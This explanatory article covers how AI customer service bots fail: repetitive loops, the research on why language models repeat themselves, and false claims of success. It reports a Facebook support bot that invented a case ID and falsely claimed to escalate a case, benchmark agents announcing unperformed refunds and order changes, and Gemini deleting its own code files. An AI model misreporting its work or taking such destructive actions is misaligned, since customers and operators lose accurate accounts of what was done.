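# AI customer service bots: repetitive loops, false claims of success and admitting failure

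## What a service bot is and the ways it can fail

A customer service chatbot is a program that answers a company's customers in ordinary language, by text or voice, either in place of human staff or before a customer reaches them. Banks, airlines, shops and social media companies use these chatbots to answer questions and, increasingly, to carry out requests such as changing an order or issuing a refund. Older chatbots follow a script, while newer ones mostly run on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Below, "service bot" means a chatbot that runs on a language model, unless it is described as "scripted".

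A service bot will eventually get a problem it cannot solve. It may then admit this and pass the customer to a person, repeat useless answers, or falsely claim to have solved the problem. A Facebook user in Washington State seems to have encountered nearly all of these responses in one support case.

### The Facebook support case

In April 2026, KIRO 7, a Seattle-area television station, reported on Daniel Fisk Bennett, a veteran and counselor whose YouTube channel has more than 100,000 subscribers. He had also started to earn money from his content on Facebook but had trouble getting paid. To fix this, he needed to change his Facebook page's name to his legal name.

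By his account, Facebook's support bot took him in circles for days. After dozens of messages, he pushed for a phone call or an email from a human. He asked the bot whether it was really escalating his case to staff or only saying so, and told it he suspected a lie. "I'm actually escalating it," the bot replied. It told him to expect a response from a human agent soon and gave him a case number. He then asked whether it had misled him about creating a support ticket. "Yeah, kinda," it answered. "I generated a fake Case ID to play along and provide a response." It said it had created no ticket and offered to try to create a real one.

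The name change went through about a month after the trouble began, while KIRO 7 was interviewing him. By then he had also complained to the state attorney general. The station asked Meta, which owns Facebook, for comment three times over ten days and had no reply by its deadline.

The account rests on the customer and one local station. Mitchell (2026) retold it for trade readers in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, without new reporting. The bot's confession is generated text, so it is weak evidence of what happened inside the system. Meta's ticket system would show whether a ticket existed.

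It is not certain which product Fisk Bennett was using. KIRO 7 called the bot Llama, which is the name of Meta's family of language models. Meta also has a support product called the Meta AI support assistant. An update to Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) dates its wider rollout to March 19, 2026, shortly before the story appeared. *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026) describes it as a tool to "help resolve account problems for you from start to finish". Meta's *Customer support* page lists functions such as resetting a password, reporting a scam, changing contact information and tracking an appeal, but not changing a page's name or passing a user to staff. If this was the bot he used, it may have been unable to do either thing he asked for. Mitchell wrote that Facebook's bot could not escalate, but offered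 no evidence.

### The parts of a service bot

A service bot is built around a language model, which writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, the program picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random each pick is. Suppose a reply so far reads "Your refund has been", and the model gives "processed" a probability of 60 percent, "issued" 30 percent and "declined" 10 percent. At temperature zero the program always picks the most likely token, so the reply continues with "processed". At higher temperatures it sometimes picks one of the other two. This step doesn't include looking up the refund, so whether the chosen word is accurate depends on what other text the model has been given.

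That text is the context, and the model rereads it at every turn. *Knowledge Augmented Finetuning Matters in both RAG and Agent Based Dialog Systems* (2025) gives the definition for a customer service dialogue. If u stands for a customer's message, r for a reply, and ⊕ for joining texts end to end, then the context at turn t is

c(t) = u(1) ⊕ r(1) ⊕ … ⊕ u(t−1) ⊕ r(t−1) ⊕ u(t)

When the customer sends a fourth message, the model's input includes all four customer messages and its own three replies. If its second reply was mistaken, that reply is still part of the input.

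The company also puts its own instructions into the context, some to set the tone and others to limit what the bot may do. *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a 2025 study of agents that change with experience, includes an example in which the first principle is to "always prioritize customer satisfaction". In the same example, the model must choose one action from a list and write a reply to the customer. The instructions call for an action that fits the reply, but the two are separate outputs and may not match.

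Many bots also look up documents. When a customer asks a question, a search program finds passages in the company's help pages or policies that seem relevant and adds them to the model's context, so the model can base its answer on them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It can supply the rule on refunds, for instance, but it cannot issue a refund.

A bot needs tools to do things such as finding or cancelling an order. A tool call is a request that the model sends to another program. That program does the work, or fails to, and sends back a result, which is added to the context. A language model that can act in this way is called an AI agent. *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used set of test tasks for service agents, is a simple example. Each test shop or airline has a database that the agent can read or change only through tool calls. The customer cannot see the database or the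 calls. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same structure in later tests, with a written policy that the agent must obey while it talks and acts.

The record is what the company's systems hold after the conversation ends, such as an order, a payment or an open ticket. Customers normally take the bot's messages as a report on the record, but different programs produce the messages and the record, and nothing guarantees that they match.

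An ordinary program controls the order in which all these parts run. The system described in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) lets the model work out what the customer wants and ask questions, while rules outside the model limit the questions and govern the transfer to a human. *ShopEase* (2026) describes a similar chain for a support system: a safety check on the query, then the customer's intent, the customer's context, document lookup, escalation, the response, and a final reflection step. A separate component handles escalation by moving the case to human review, so in a system built like this, a bot's message saying "I'm escalating it" does not by itself transfer the case.

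### Scripted bots

A scripted bot does not use a language model to write its replies. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the United States Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes the two usual designs. One leads the customer through a tree of menu options, and the other matches keywords in the question to prepared answers. U.S. Bank's Smart Assistant, which dates from 2020, follows rules of this kind and can also transfer money and dispute transactions. But a scripted bot cannot handle a request its rules don't cover, and a customer who doesn't use the right phrase may get the same page of frequently asked questions each time.

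A scripted bot can only output sentences that somebody wrote in advance, perhaps with a name or number filled in. It could still give a false confirmation if a programmer made the message appear before the order system had responded. That error would recur in the same form every time, and an engineer could find it by reading the script. A language model can write new sentences, which lets it answer unexpected questions but also lets it write a friendly message with a plausible case number for a case that doesn't exist.

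### What can follow when the bot cannot solve the problem

A bot can fail because policy forbids the request, the bot has no tool for it, a tool call fails, or the model misreads what the customer wants. What happens to the customer next depends mostly on what the bot writes after the failure and on whether the case reaches anyone else.

When a bot cannot finish a task, the best remaining outcome is for it to admit this and pass the customer to a member of staff, along with the history of the case. This takes staff time and may make the customer wait, but it gives the problem to someone with the power to act.

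A bot can also admit failure and offer nothing further. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), a study of agents that wrongly report success, gives "I'm unable to apply that override" as typical wording. The customer at least knows that nothing has changed and can try another route, if the company has one. WRTV reporters covering people whom Meta had locked out of their accounts could find no customer service phone number for the company (*Indy restaurant owner says Meta wrongfully accused her of child exploitation*). In The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026), Jasmine Ault of Toronto described losing a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts that September. She could reach only chatbots, which did not resolve the issue. The story does not include what they told her, so they may have admitted failure or kept her in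 a loop.

The third possibility is a conversation loop, in which the customer keeps getting answers or actions that have already failed. The CFPB calls these "doom loops" and traces many of them to requests the bot can't handle, with no way to reach a person. One complainant disputed a debt with a company where they had no account, and the chat kept telling them to log in. This differs from a text loop, in which the model gets stuck repeating the same words or reasoning steps in its own output. The replies in a conversation loop can be fluent, varied and polite.

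False success occurs when a bot says a task is done but the record shows that it is not. In Advani's example, an airline agent reports that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the database contains neither change. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of automated methods for judging service agents, describes a fuller case. A simulated customer asked how many t-shirt options a shop sold and wanted all pending t-shirt orders changed to purple, size S, v-neck, polyester. The agent checked the customer's identity, listed the options and reported both modifications complete. Twelve of its thirteen tool calls were correct, but one pending order never changed. The simulated customer left satisfied. The conversation scored 7 out of 7 on two automated satisfaction ratings and 5.5 from a panel of people.

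A real customer in that position would have no reason to ask for help until the wrong shirt arrived. False success is therefore worse than an open refusal, and in some ways worse than a loop, because a customer stuck in a loop at least knows the problem remains.

*VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of agents that talk to customers by phone, reviewed failed calls and found at least 27 clear mismatches between what an agent announced and what the evidence showed. In 14 of them, no tool result supported the claim, and in four, the claim contradicted a tool result. In the other nine, the agent announced something too early or misdescribed the existing situation. If an agent has no tool for a job, any false claim it makes about that job will be unsupported. An agent that contradicts a tool result had the right answer in its context but wrote something else.

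False claims of success can also occur without a language model. The CFPB quotes a bank customer who said a chat agent told them that a dispute would be opened and a credit would follow within 48 hours. A second agent later confirmed that the first had not opened a dispute. It is unclear from the complaint whether these agents were programs or people.

If Fisk Bennett's account is right, the Facebook case began with a conversation loop that lasted days. The bot then made a false claim of success. It said it had started a handover to a person, though not that it had changed the page name, and a case number made it look as if the handover had been recorded. The bot admitted failure only when asked directly, and even then no person took over.

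A false handover is also easy to misclassify. Advani sorts failed conversations by the wording of the last message and counts phrases such as "transferred to a human" as signs of honest failure. That is reasonable in most cases, but the wording cannot show whether anyone received the case.

### Wrong statements about policy

News reports often group false success with another error, in which a bot misstates the company's rules or prices. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes two well-known examples. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, although the airline didn't allow retroactive claims. In April 2025, a support bot named Sam at Cursor, an AI coding software company, told a developer that each subscription now covered a single device. Cursor had no such rule. Mitchell adds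 a 2026 case in which the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed a customer with a typo that made a subscription price appear to more than double. When the customer questioned the price, the bot confirmed it.

All three customers got false information that could have cost them money, but none of the bots claimed to have done anything. Someone can check statements like these against the company's policy or price list. Document lookup may prevent some of them by putting the right page into the context, provided that the company's own text is correct, which it was not in the toilet paper case. Document lookup would not have helped with the t-shirts, because an agent can quote a shop's rules on order changes perfectly and still be wrong about a particular order. Checking that requires the order database.

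## Why a language model repeats itself

The customer in the Facebook case was stuck in a loop over days of messages, whereas a text loop happens within a single reply and can run until the model reaches its length limit. Text loops come from the way a model builds new text on its own earlier text, so they can start without a strict policy or a missing tool.

### How a phrase reinforces itself

In ordinary text, a name or an order number that appears once will probably appear again. Models therefore learn to copy from their context, which includes whatever they have just written. Each time a model writes a phrase, it adds another copy to the context and becomes more likely to write the phrase again.

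In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues documented this repetition in OpenAI's GPT-2, one of the first large language models. They gave it the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes and generated the rest with beam search, a method that looks for the most probable text overall. GPT-2 soon began writing the name of a Mexican university over and over. The researchers also found that a phrase became more probable with each repetition. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even ones put together at random.

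Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, trained a model on Wikipedia text, fed it the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of every token on each repetition. In one of their examples, the model usually gives "oranges" a higher probability after "I love" if "I love oranges" already appears earlier in the text. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 percent of tokens, and further copies raised it almost steadily until it levelled off. The probability rose fastest for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the kind a model at temperature zero tends to write. People rarely repeat a sentence back to back, and such repeats make up about 0.02 percent of the sentences in the Wikipedia text.

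A small rise in the probability of each token makes a model much more likely to repeat a whole sentence, because the probability of repeating the sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token in a six-token sentence has a probability of 0.5, the model repeats the whole sentence about 1.6 percent of the time. This rises to 53 percent at 0.9 per token and 94 percent at 0.99.

A language model repeats itself partly because of attention, the mechanism by which it weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular Reasoning* that attention in the models they examined concentrated on the very start of the text and on the latest tokens. This normally works well, but once the latest tokens are all copies of one sentence, the model draws mostly on that sentence.

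Choosing tokens at random can break a loop, because an unlikely token sometimes comes up. But most programs don't choose among all tokens. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p, in which the program keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough to cover a set share of the probability such as 90 percent, and picks among those. This removes thousands of improbable tokens that would otherwise turn the text into nonsense. It can also remove every token that would end a loop, as Chen and Wang (2026) showed in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*. If the share is set to 90 percent and the repeating token alone has a probability of at least 90 percent, the program keeps no other token, and the next repetition is certain.

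Chen and Wang tested this on eleven open models (anyone can download their files) by feeding them passages repeated up to 200 times. By the last ten repetitions, between 71 and 100 percent of the passages had locked with the 90 percent cut, and none had locked without it.

### Looping in reasoning models

Looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found in *Repetition In Repetition Out* that models loop more when their training text contains more repetition. Looping returned in reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. These chains are full of restating, checking and starting over, and reasoning models learn from examples written in the same way.

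In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures between 0 and 1. The researchers counted a response as looping if some string of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. They set the threshold this high because nearly all the extra responses caught by a looser one, ten tokens appearing ten times, were harmless, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression.

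All nine models looped at low temperatures, and looping fell as the temperature rose. At temperature zero, larger models in the same family looped less. Among versions of Alibaba's Qwen trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the looping rate was 76 percent at 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), 49 percent at 7 billion and 37 percent at 32 billion.

OpenThinker3-1.5B is a small "student" model trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger "teacher," QwQ-32B. At temperature zero, the student looped in 30 percent of responses and the teacher in 4 percent. A student that had learned its teacher's behavior perfectly would loop about as rarely as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues see errors in learning as a key cause of looping.

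Models also generally looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51 percent of its attempts at the hardest 20 problems and 13 percent at the easiest 20. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then kept announcing it, with lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

The link between model size and looping is less certain than the Qwen figures suggest. Duan and colleagues wrote 700 tasks meant to provoke loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and logical paradoxes, and found no significant relation between size and looping rate. The rate for the distilled Qwen models fell from 62 percent at 7 billion parameters to 50 percent at 32 billion, but the rate for the newer Qwen3 models stayed close to 30 percent from 8 billion to 32 billion.

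### How errors in learning produce loops

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways imperfect learning leads to a loop. The first arises when the step that would make progress is hard to learn and a step that makes no progress, such as restating a known fact, is easy. They call this risk aversion, although it doesn't involve weighing risks.

The researchers found an example in a problem about pairing twelve letters into words. OpenThinker3-1.5B began sensibly, then kept restating that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order, and never stopped. The researchers cut the text just before the final loop and had both models continue from there. The student looped in all five attempts, while the teacher never did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for any of the insights needed to solve the problem. It found at least one in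 34 of the teacher's continuations and in 1 of the student's.

Suppose the training text covers five kinds of problem, each with its own correct next step. In 100 examples, 20 of each kind, the writer restates a known fact 30 times and takes the correct step 70 times, or 14 times for each kind. A model that can tell the kinds apart will learn to take the correct step with probability 0.7. A model that can't will match its training text best by copying the overall frequencies, so it will give restating a probability of 0.3, more than the 0.14 it gives each of the five other steps.

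In general, if the easy step has probability p and the model can't distinguish n hard steps, it gives each hard step probability (1 − p)/n. Pipis and colleagues prove this for a learner that ignores the context. At temperature zero, the model picks the easy step whenever p is larger than (1 − p)/n. If p is 0.3, three indistinguishable hard steps are enough to make the model always repeat, although its training examples made progress 70 percent of the time.

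The program applies the temperature, T, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.2, the power is 5, so restating gets 0.3⁵, or 0.00243, and the five other steps together get 5 × 0.14⁵, or about 0.00027. After rescaling, the model restates with probability 0.90. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change, so the model restates with probability 0.3.

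| Temperature | Chance of repeating at one step | Chance of ten repeats in a row | Chance of at least one correct step in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.000006 | 0.78 |

The last column assumes that a wrong step leads back to the same choice. In that case, temperature 1 makes ten repeats in a row very unlikely, but the model still needs about seven tries on average to find the correct step. A model that had learned the task properly would need between one and two. Raising the temperature removes most of the visible looping but doesn't fix the poor learning behind it, which is why Pipis and colleagues call it a stopgap.

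The table also treats the probabilities as fixed, but in practice they shift toward the repeated text as a loop goes on. A top-p cutoff can also make repetition more likely. At temperature 0.2, the chance of restating is slightly above 0.9, so if the program adjusts for temperature and then applies a top-p cutoff of 0.9, restating becomes certain again.

Pipis and colleagues tested the idea on small models trained to find a route through a simple network. The route led from a starting point to a hub with five branches, one of which ended at the goal. In the training routes, each move went toward the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. At temperature zero, the trained model often moved back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in 5.5 percent of cases, well below the 20 percent expected from guessing a branch. When the training routes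 also explored wrong branches, accuracy at temperature 1 was about 72 percent, and the model's routes averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

The other proposed cause is that the model keeps making the same error. On another contest problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake, continued until it reached a contradiction, then started again and made the same mistake, several times over.

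To reproduce this, the researchers changed the training routes so that each visit to the hub was followed by one of the five branches, chosen at random. A perfect learner would give every branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close, with small errors, but at temperature zero it always takes the most probable branch, so a branch at 0.21 is chosen every time over four others at just under 0.20. The errors also persisted between visits, and the same branch ranked first on 80 percent of consecutive visits to the hub. The second-ranked branch stayed the same on 60 percent of consecutive visits, even though the model never took it at temperature zero, which suggests that the model was not simply copying its earlier choices.

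Because these errors were small, raising the temperature helped much more here. Accuracy rose from 44 percent at temperature zero to about 99 percent at the higher temperatures, and at temperature 1 the routes were about as long as a perfect learner's.

A last experiment links both causes to self-reinforcement. In the setting with the hard choice at the hub, the researchers made one in every thousand training routes an endless loop between the start and the hub. This hardly changed how the model began a route, but once it had looped a few times, its probability of returning to the start climbed toward 1.

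These small networks are far simpler than a real chain of reasoning, and Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that other factors probably contribute to loops in real models. They also had to retrain some of the small models after Taehyun Kim pointed out an error in how they padded the training data. The correction changed some details but not the main conclusions, and the error did not affect the tests on existing models.

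### Warning signs before a loop

Duan and colleagues looked for signs of a loop that appear before the wording starts to repeat. They distinguished loops of digits, as in an endless decimal, from loops of statements. In the statement loops, the model first kept returning to the same few ideas in different words, and later repeated itself word for word.

The shift tended to come when the model had reached an impasse. Words such as "But" and "Wait", which open a fresh attempt or a doubt, became unusually frequent just before the repetition, and the model's attention concentrated on them. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a similar state under the name "doom looping", in which a model spends thousands of tokens rephrasing one uncertain fact without settling it. (The CFPB uses nearly the same phrase for customers stuck with a bot.)

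Duan and colleagues built an alarm from these signs. For each sentence i, a simple classifier reads the model's internal activity and gives a score x(i), which is higher when the activity resembles a loop. The alarm keeps a running total

S(i) = max(0, S(i−1) + x(i) − r)

where r is the average score in normal text. One odd sentence adds little, but a series of them pushes the total up. The alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

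Across eight models, the alarm caught between 64 and 76 percent of statement loops before they began, on average 36 to 51 sentences ahead. It also went off in 24 to 34 percent of cases without a loop. About half of the test cases were loops, so a larger share of its warnings were right than would be where loops are rarer. If a company ran the best version on 10,000 chains of reasoning, of which 100 would loop, the alarm would catch about 75 loops and raise more than 2,300 false alarms. Only about 3 percent of its warnings would be right. The alarm also needs access to the model's internal activity, which a company that rents a model over the internet doesn't normally have.

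### Remedies and their costs

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy, and most providers of reasoning models recommend it. But Duan and colleagues still found loops of digits at temperature 1, and they note that higher temperatures often make reasoning less accurate. Raising the temperature is also risky for a service bot. In the earlier refund example, it makes the bot choose "declined" more often, regardless of what happened to the refund.

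A repetition penalty lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared, but a loop can continue if the penalty is weak. Chen and Wang calculate that with a 90 percent cutoff, subtracting 2 from a token's logit (the raw score used to compute its probability) raises the probability at which the loop locks from 0.9 to 0.985. Many loops exceed that probability, so only a penalty that keeps growing can guarantee an exit.

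A strong repetition penalty damages text that ought to repeat. In tests described in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, a strong penalty turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus", because the usual wording had already appeared. In a service bot, this would garble the sentence it needs to admit failure. Order numbers and customers' names also have to stay the same each time they appear.

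*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) presents DRY, a more selective penalty that targets tokens that would continue a copied passage. The penalty grows exponentially with the length of the copy. To protect formatting, DRY restarts its count of that length at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. Chen and Wang found that a loop with only a few tokens between such marks therefore never builds up a large penalty. In their tests, all 199 loops that continued despite DRY had at most seven tokens between marks. DRY also lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points.

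Chen and Wang propose counting how often the same continuation has already occurred, regardless of punctuation. When this count replaced DRY's length rule, 1 of 1,800 structured outputs ran to the length limit and accuracy stayed at its normal level, but the models produced fewer new items when writing lists.

Changes to training address the cause more directly. Xu, Liu and colleagues made artificial texts in which one sentence repeats many times, and trained the model to give each further copy a lower probability. This reduced loops without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Li and colleagues greatly reduced loops by making the model ignore some of the repeated words in its training data. In the hub experiment, Pipis and colleagues removed looping at temperature zero by training on routes that favored branches not yet visited. For larger models they suggest adding short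 hints at the points that are hard for a student, but they haven't tested this. These remedies are mostly for the developers who train models, so a company that buys access to a finished model has to rely on those developers.

*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a method for breaking loops while the model is writing. A model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and in a loop this store fills up with near-identical entries. LoopGuard checks the latest 256 tokens for three signs: few distinct tokens, text that compresses to a much smaller size, and a run of very confident predictions. If at least two appear and the repetition persists, it deletes the repeated part from the store. It keeps the entries for the first 32 tokens, which hold the start of the instructions, along with those for a thin sample of older text and some recent text from outside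 the loop.

The team tested LoopGuard on two very small models, with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, using prompts designed to cause loops. The models looped in 93.5 to 100 percent of runs without LoopGuard and in 1.3 to 2.7 percent with it. LoopGuard did not reduce accuracy on a separate set of questions. However, the loop tests measured whether the repetition stopped, and a model can stop repeating itself without finishing its task. The researchers also say that LoopGuard may miss text that repeats the same meaning in different words.

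### The Gemini case

In the summer of 2025, users of Google's commercial chatbot Gemini reported text loops. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* describes the case that drew the most attention. A Reddit user had left Gemini working on a compiler, a program that translates code, in the code editor Cursor. After its first attempt to fix the program, Gemini wrote that it was "cautiously optimistic", but that fix and more than 20 others failed. Its log comments became steadily gloomier until it called itself a disgrace to its profession, its species and the universe, and then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

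This would easily count as a loop under the test that Pipis and colleagues used. If the phrase and its full stop take five tokens, any 30-token string covers six copies and recurs about 80 times. The despair is generated text and isn't evidence of a feeling. PC Gamer suggests that Gemini may have picked up the tone from frustrated programmers' posts in its training data, which is plausible but unproven.

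Android Authority reported that Gemini called itself "useless" and an "idiot" while merging old files for another Reddit user. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* describes a June case in which Gemini wrote that nobody could trust it any more and then deleted the code files it had created, which did more harm than the repetition.

On August 7, 2025, Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, called the problem an "annoying infinite looping bug" and said the company was working on a fix. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said in Ars Technica's *Google Gemini struggles to write code* that the bug affected less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic, and that Google had released updates that partly addressed it but had not yet fully fixed it. We can't tell from that percentage how many people were affected. In a service that handles a million requests, it could be almost 10,000 requests.

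Calling it a bug also does not explain what caused it. The chatbot reached an impasse, made repeated fresh attempts and finally repeated itself word for word. This resembles the sequence Duan and colleagues describe, but only Google could check whether the mechanism was the same. It is also unclear whether the problem came back. Kilpatrick had not posted a follow-up when PC Gamer published its story, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* describes only June to early August 2025.

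### From mathematics tests to customer service

Most of these measurements come from small open models working on contest mathematics or on tasks designed to cause loops, often at temperature zero. A typical service bot works under easier conditions because its replies are short, whereas LoopGuard mostly intervened after 800 to 1,300 tokens. Pipis and colleagues also found that several ordinary chat models looped very little, even when reasoning models from the same family looped heavily. A rate such as 76 percent therefore doesn't indicate how often a customer will see a text loop.

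The closest evidence on commercial models comes from Duan and colleagues, who tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Neither looped on the contest problems or on a set of graduate-level questions. On the tasks meant to provoke loops, they looped in about 5 to 7 percent of cases, nearly always in strings of digits. Loops of statements, which a customer would be more likely to see, appeared in at most 2 of 700 tasks. Some other commercial models had overall rates above 20 percent. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, and none of the 700 tasks involved a customer.

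The risk is probably higher in parts of the bot's work that customers don't see. Chen and Wang found that loops are more common in structured output, such as lists and data records, than in prose. With default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21 percent of its structured outputs and none of its prose outputs, while Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16 percent of its structured outputs and 7 percent of its prose outputs. Tool calls are usually structured output too. A bot that loops while writing one may never send it, and the customer would see only a long wait or an error message. A company that runs a small open model at temperature zero, to save money or keep replies consistent, is also closer to the test conditions than one using a large commercial model.

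Loops can also cost the company money, because providers usually charge by the token. In *Gemini 2.5 Model Bug Causing Massive Bills*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer blamed a sharp rise in their June bill on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they said sometimes produced huge amounts of repetitive text. Nobody has independently confirmed the account.

Limiting the length of each output caps this cost, and a short program can search each reply for repeated strings before the bot sends it. Such a program would have caught the 86 copies of "I am a disgrace", but it would miss a bot that rewords the same useless advice each time.

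## Why a support conversation goes in circles

A support conversation often goes in circles because the customer has asked for something the bot has no means of doing. When the customer asks again, the bot has the same information as before, so it rewords the same useless advice. This can happen even when the bot's language model is working normally.

### A request the bot has no tool for

Suppose a customer orders a lamp and then moves house, and the parcel ships to the old address. The shop's bot can only look up orders and search the help pages. Only the courier can redirect the parcel, and the bot has no connection to the courier's system.

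The customer asks the bot to send the order to the new address. The order tool returns "shipped" and the old address. The search tool converts the message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares this with the lists for the help pages. It returns the closest match, a page on changing a delivery address. According to the page, customers can press "Edit address" until the order ships. The model turns this into friendly instructions.

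The customer finds that the button doesn't work and writes back. The message is still about changing a delivery address, so the search returns the same page. The parcel is still on its way to the old address. The complaint is the only new information the model has, so its next reply contains an apology, a suggestion to refresh the browser and the same instructions.

On the third attempt, the customer avoids the word "address" and asks for the lamp to go "where I live now". The search compares meanings rather than words, so it still returns the page that has already failed to help, and a better search would return it even more reliably.

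The probability of a reply r(t) at turn t depends on everything in the model's input:

P( r(t) | c(t), d(t), s(t) )

Here c(t) is the conversation so far, d(t) is the text the search found, and s(t) is the result of the order lookup. In this example, d and s are the same at every turn, and c gains only another version of the request and another reply that didn't help.

A good model could still get out of the loop. The order has shipped, the help page allows changes only before shipping, and the customer has reported that the button doesn't work. The model could work out from this that it can't change the address, and tell the customer. But nothing in the setup guarantees that it will, and a company instruction to answer only from the help pages would make it less likely, since no page covers parcels already in transit.

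The three replies might have no sentences in common, so the loop is visible only in the record, which is the same after the third reply as it was before the first.

### How a scripted bot returns to its menu

A scripted bot gets into the same situation more directly. The Dutch newspaper De Telegraaf (2023) explained that such a bot often works well for standard questions, but if it doesn't have the answer, it probably doesn't recognize the question either.

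Niek Hogenboom, co-founder of the Dutch company Minimal AI, told the business news site De Ondernemer that a bot in this position presents its options again. His company sells AI agents to web shops, so he has a commercial reason to criticize older bots. But the CFPB described much the same behavior in its 2023 review.

Wiep Hamstra, who studies customer service chatbots, told De Ondernemer that they have trouble with questions such as whether a customer may bring a guide dog into the shop. Suppose a bot checks this message for keywords such as "order", "return" and "opening hours", finds none and shows its menu. The customer picks the option for visiting a shop, gets the opening hours and asks again, and the bot shows the menu again. It is back in the state it started in, so another attempt is no more likely to succeed.

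Rephrasing a question can help only if the bot's script contains an answer. Suppose the script has a branch about animals, and each new wording has a 20 percent chance of containing one of its keywords. The customer's chance of reaching that branch within four attempts is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent. If the branch doesn't exist, the chance is zero no matter how often the customer tries. A failed attempt brings up the same menu in both cases, so the customer can't tell whether it is worth trying again.

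### Answering before the details are in

A language model can understand the guide dog question in almost any wording, which removes much of this problem. But it can answer before it has the information it needs.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much it matters when a user reveals a request gradually. They split 600 instructions from existing tests into small pieces. The tasks included writing code, querying a database, calling tools and solving arithmetic problems. The model GPT-4o-mini then simulated a user who revealed at most one piece per message.

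In one problem, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it receives the melting rate will give three hours instead of the correct five.

The researchers tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations, running each instruction ten times per setting. When a model got the instruction in pieces over several messages, its score was on average 39 percent lower than when it got the whole instruction in one message, so a score of 90 would fall to about 55. When the models got all the pieces at once as a bulleted list, they kept about 95 percent of their normal score, so splitting the instruction had lost little information.

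Turning a request into tool calls was the task most like a service bot's work. On this task, scores fell from 95 to 63 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and from 98 to 36 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's best runs (the 90th percentile) with its worst (the 10th). When the request was spread over several messages, the best runs scored 16 percent lower than with a single message, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points. A model could therefore succeed in one conversation and fail in the next with the same request. This suggests that a customer who is getting nowhere may do better to start a new chat with all the details in the first message than to keep trying in the old one.

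The researchers found several causes of the drop. Models proposed complete answers too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on those answers even when the answers were wrong. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. Their replies were long, and longer replies tend to contain more assumptions.

Simple fixes helped only a little. When a program repeated everything the user had said so far at each turn, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59 to 65, still below the 93 it reached with a single message. Setting the temperature to zero made single-message answers much more consistent, but in the longer conversations the best and worst runs still differed by about 30 points.

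The simulated user was more cooperative than many real customers, since it stayed on the subject and always supplied enough information in the end. Laban and colleagues therefore think the drop is probably larger in real conversations. But they measured wrong answers rather than loops, and every instruction had a solution. Their results explain how a bot can keep acting on a wrong idea of what the customer wants, but they don't cover the customer with the lamp, whose request was clear from the start.

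Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the cause in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models can do these tasks but misread what the user intends, and report that a method based on this idea significantly reduced the drop in a range of models.

*Found in Conversation* (2026) supports the view that models already have the ability. It describes a training method that teaches a model to wait to answer while details are missing, and then to answer as it would have if given the complete instruction at once. The method raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, from 45 to 72 percent without any other source of correct answers.

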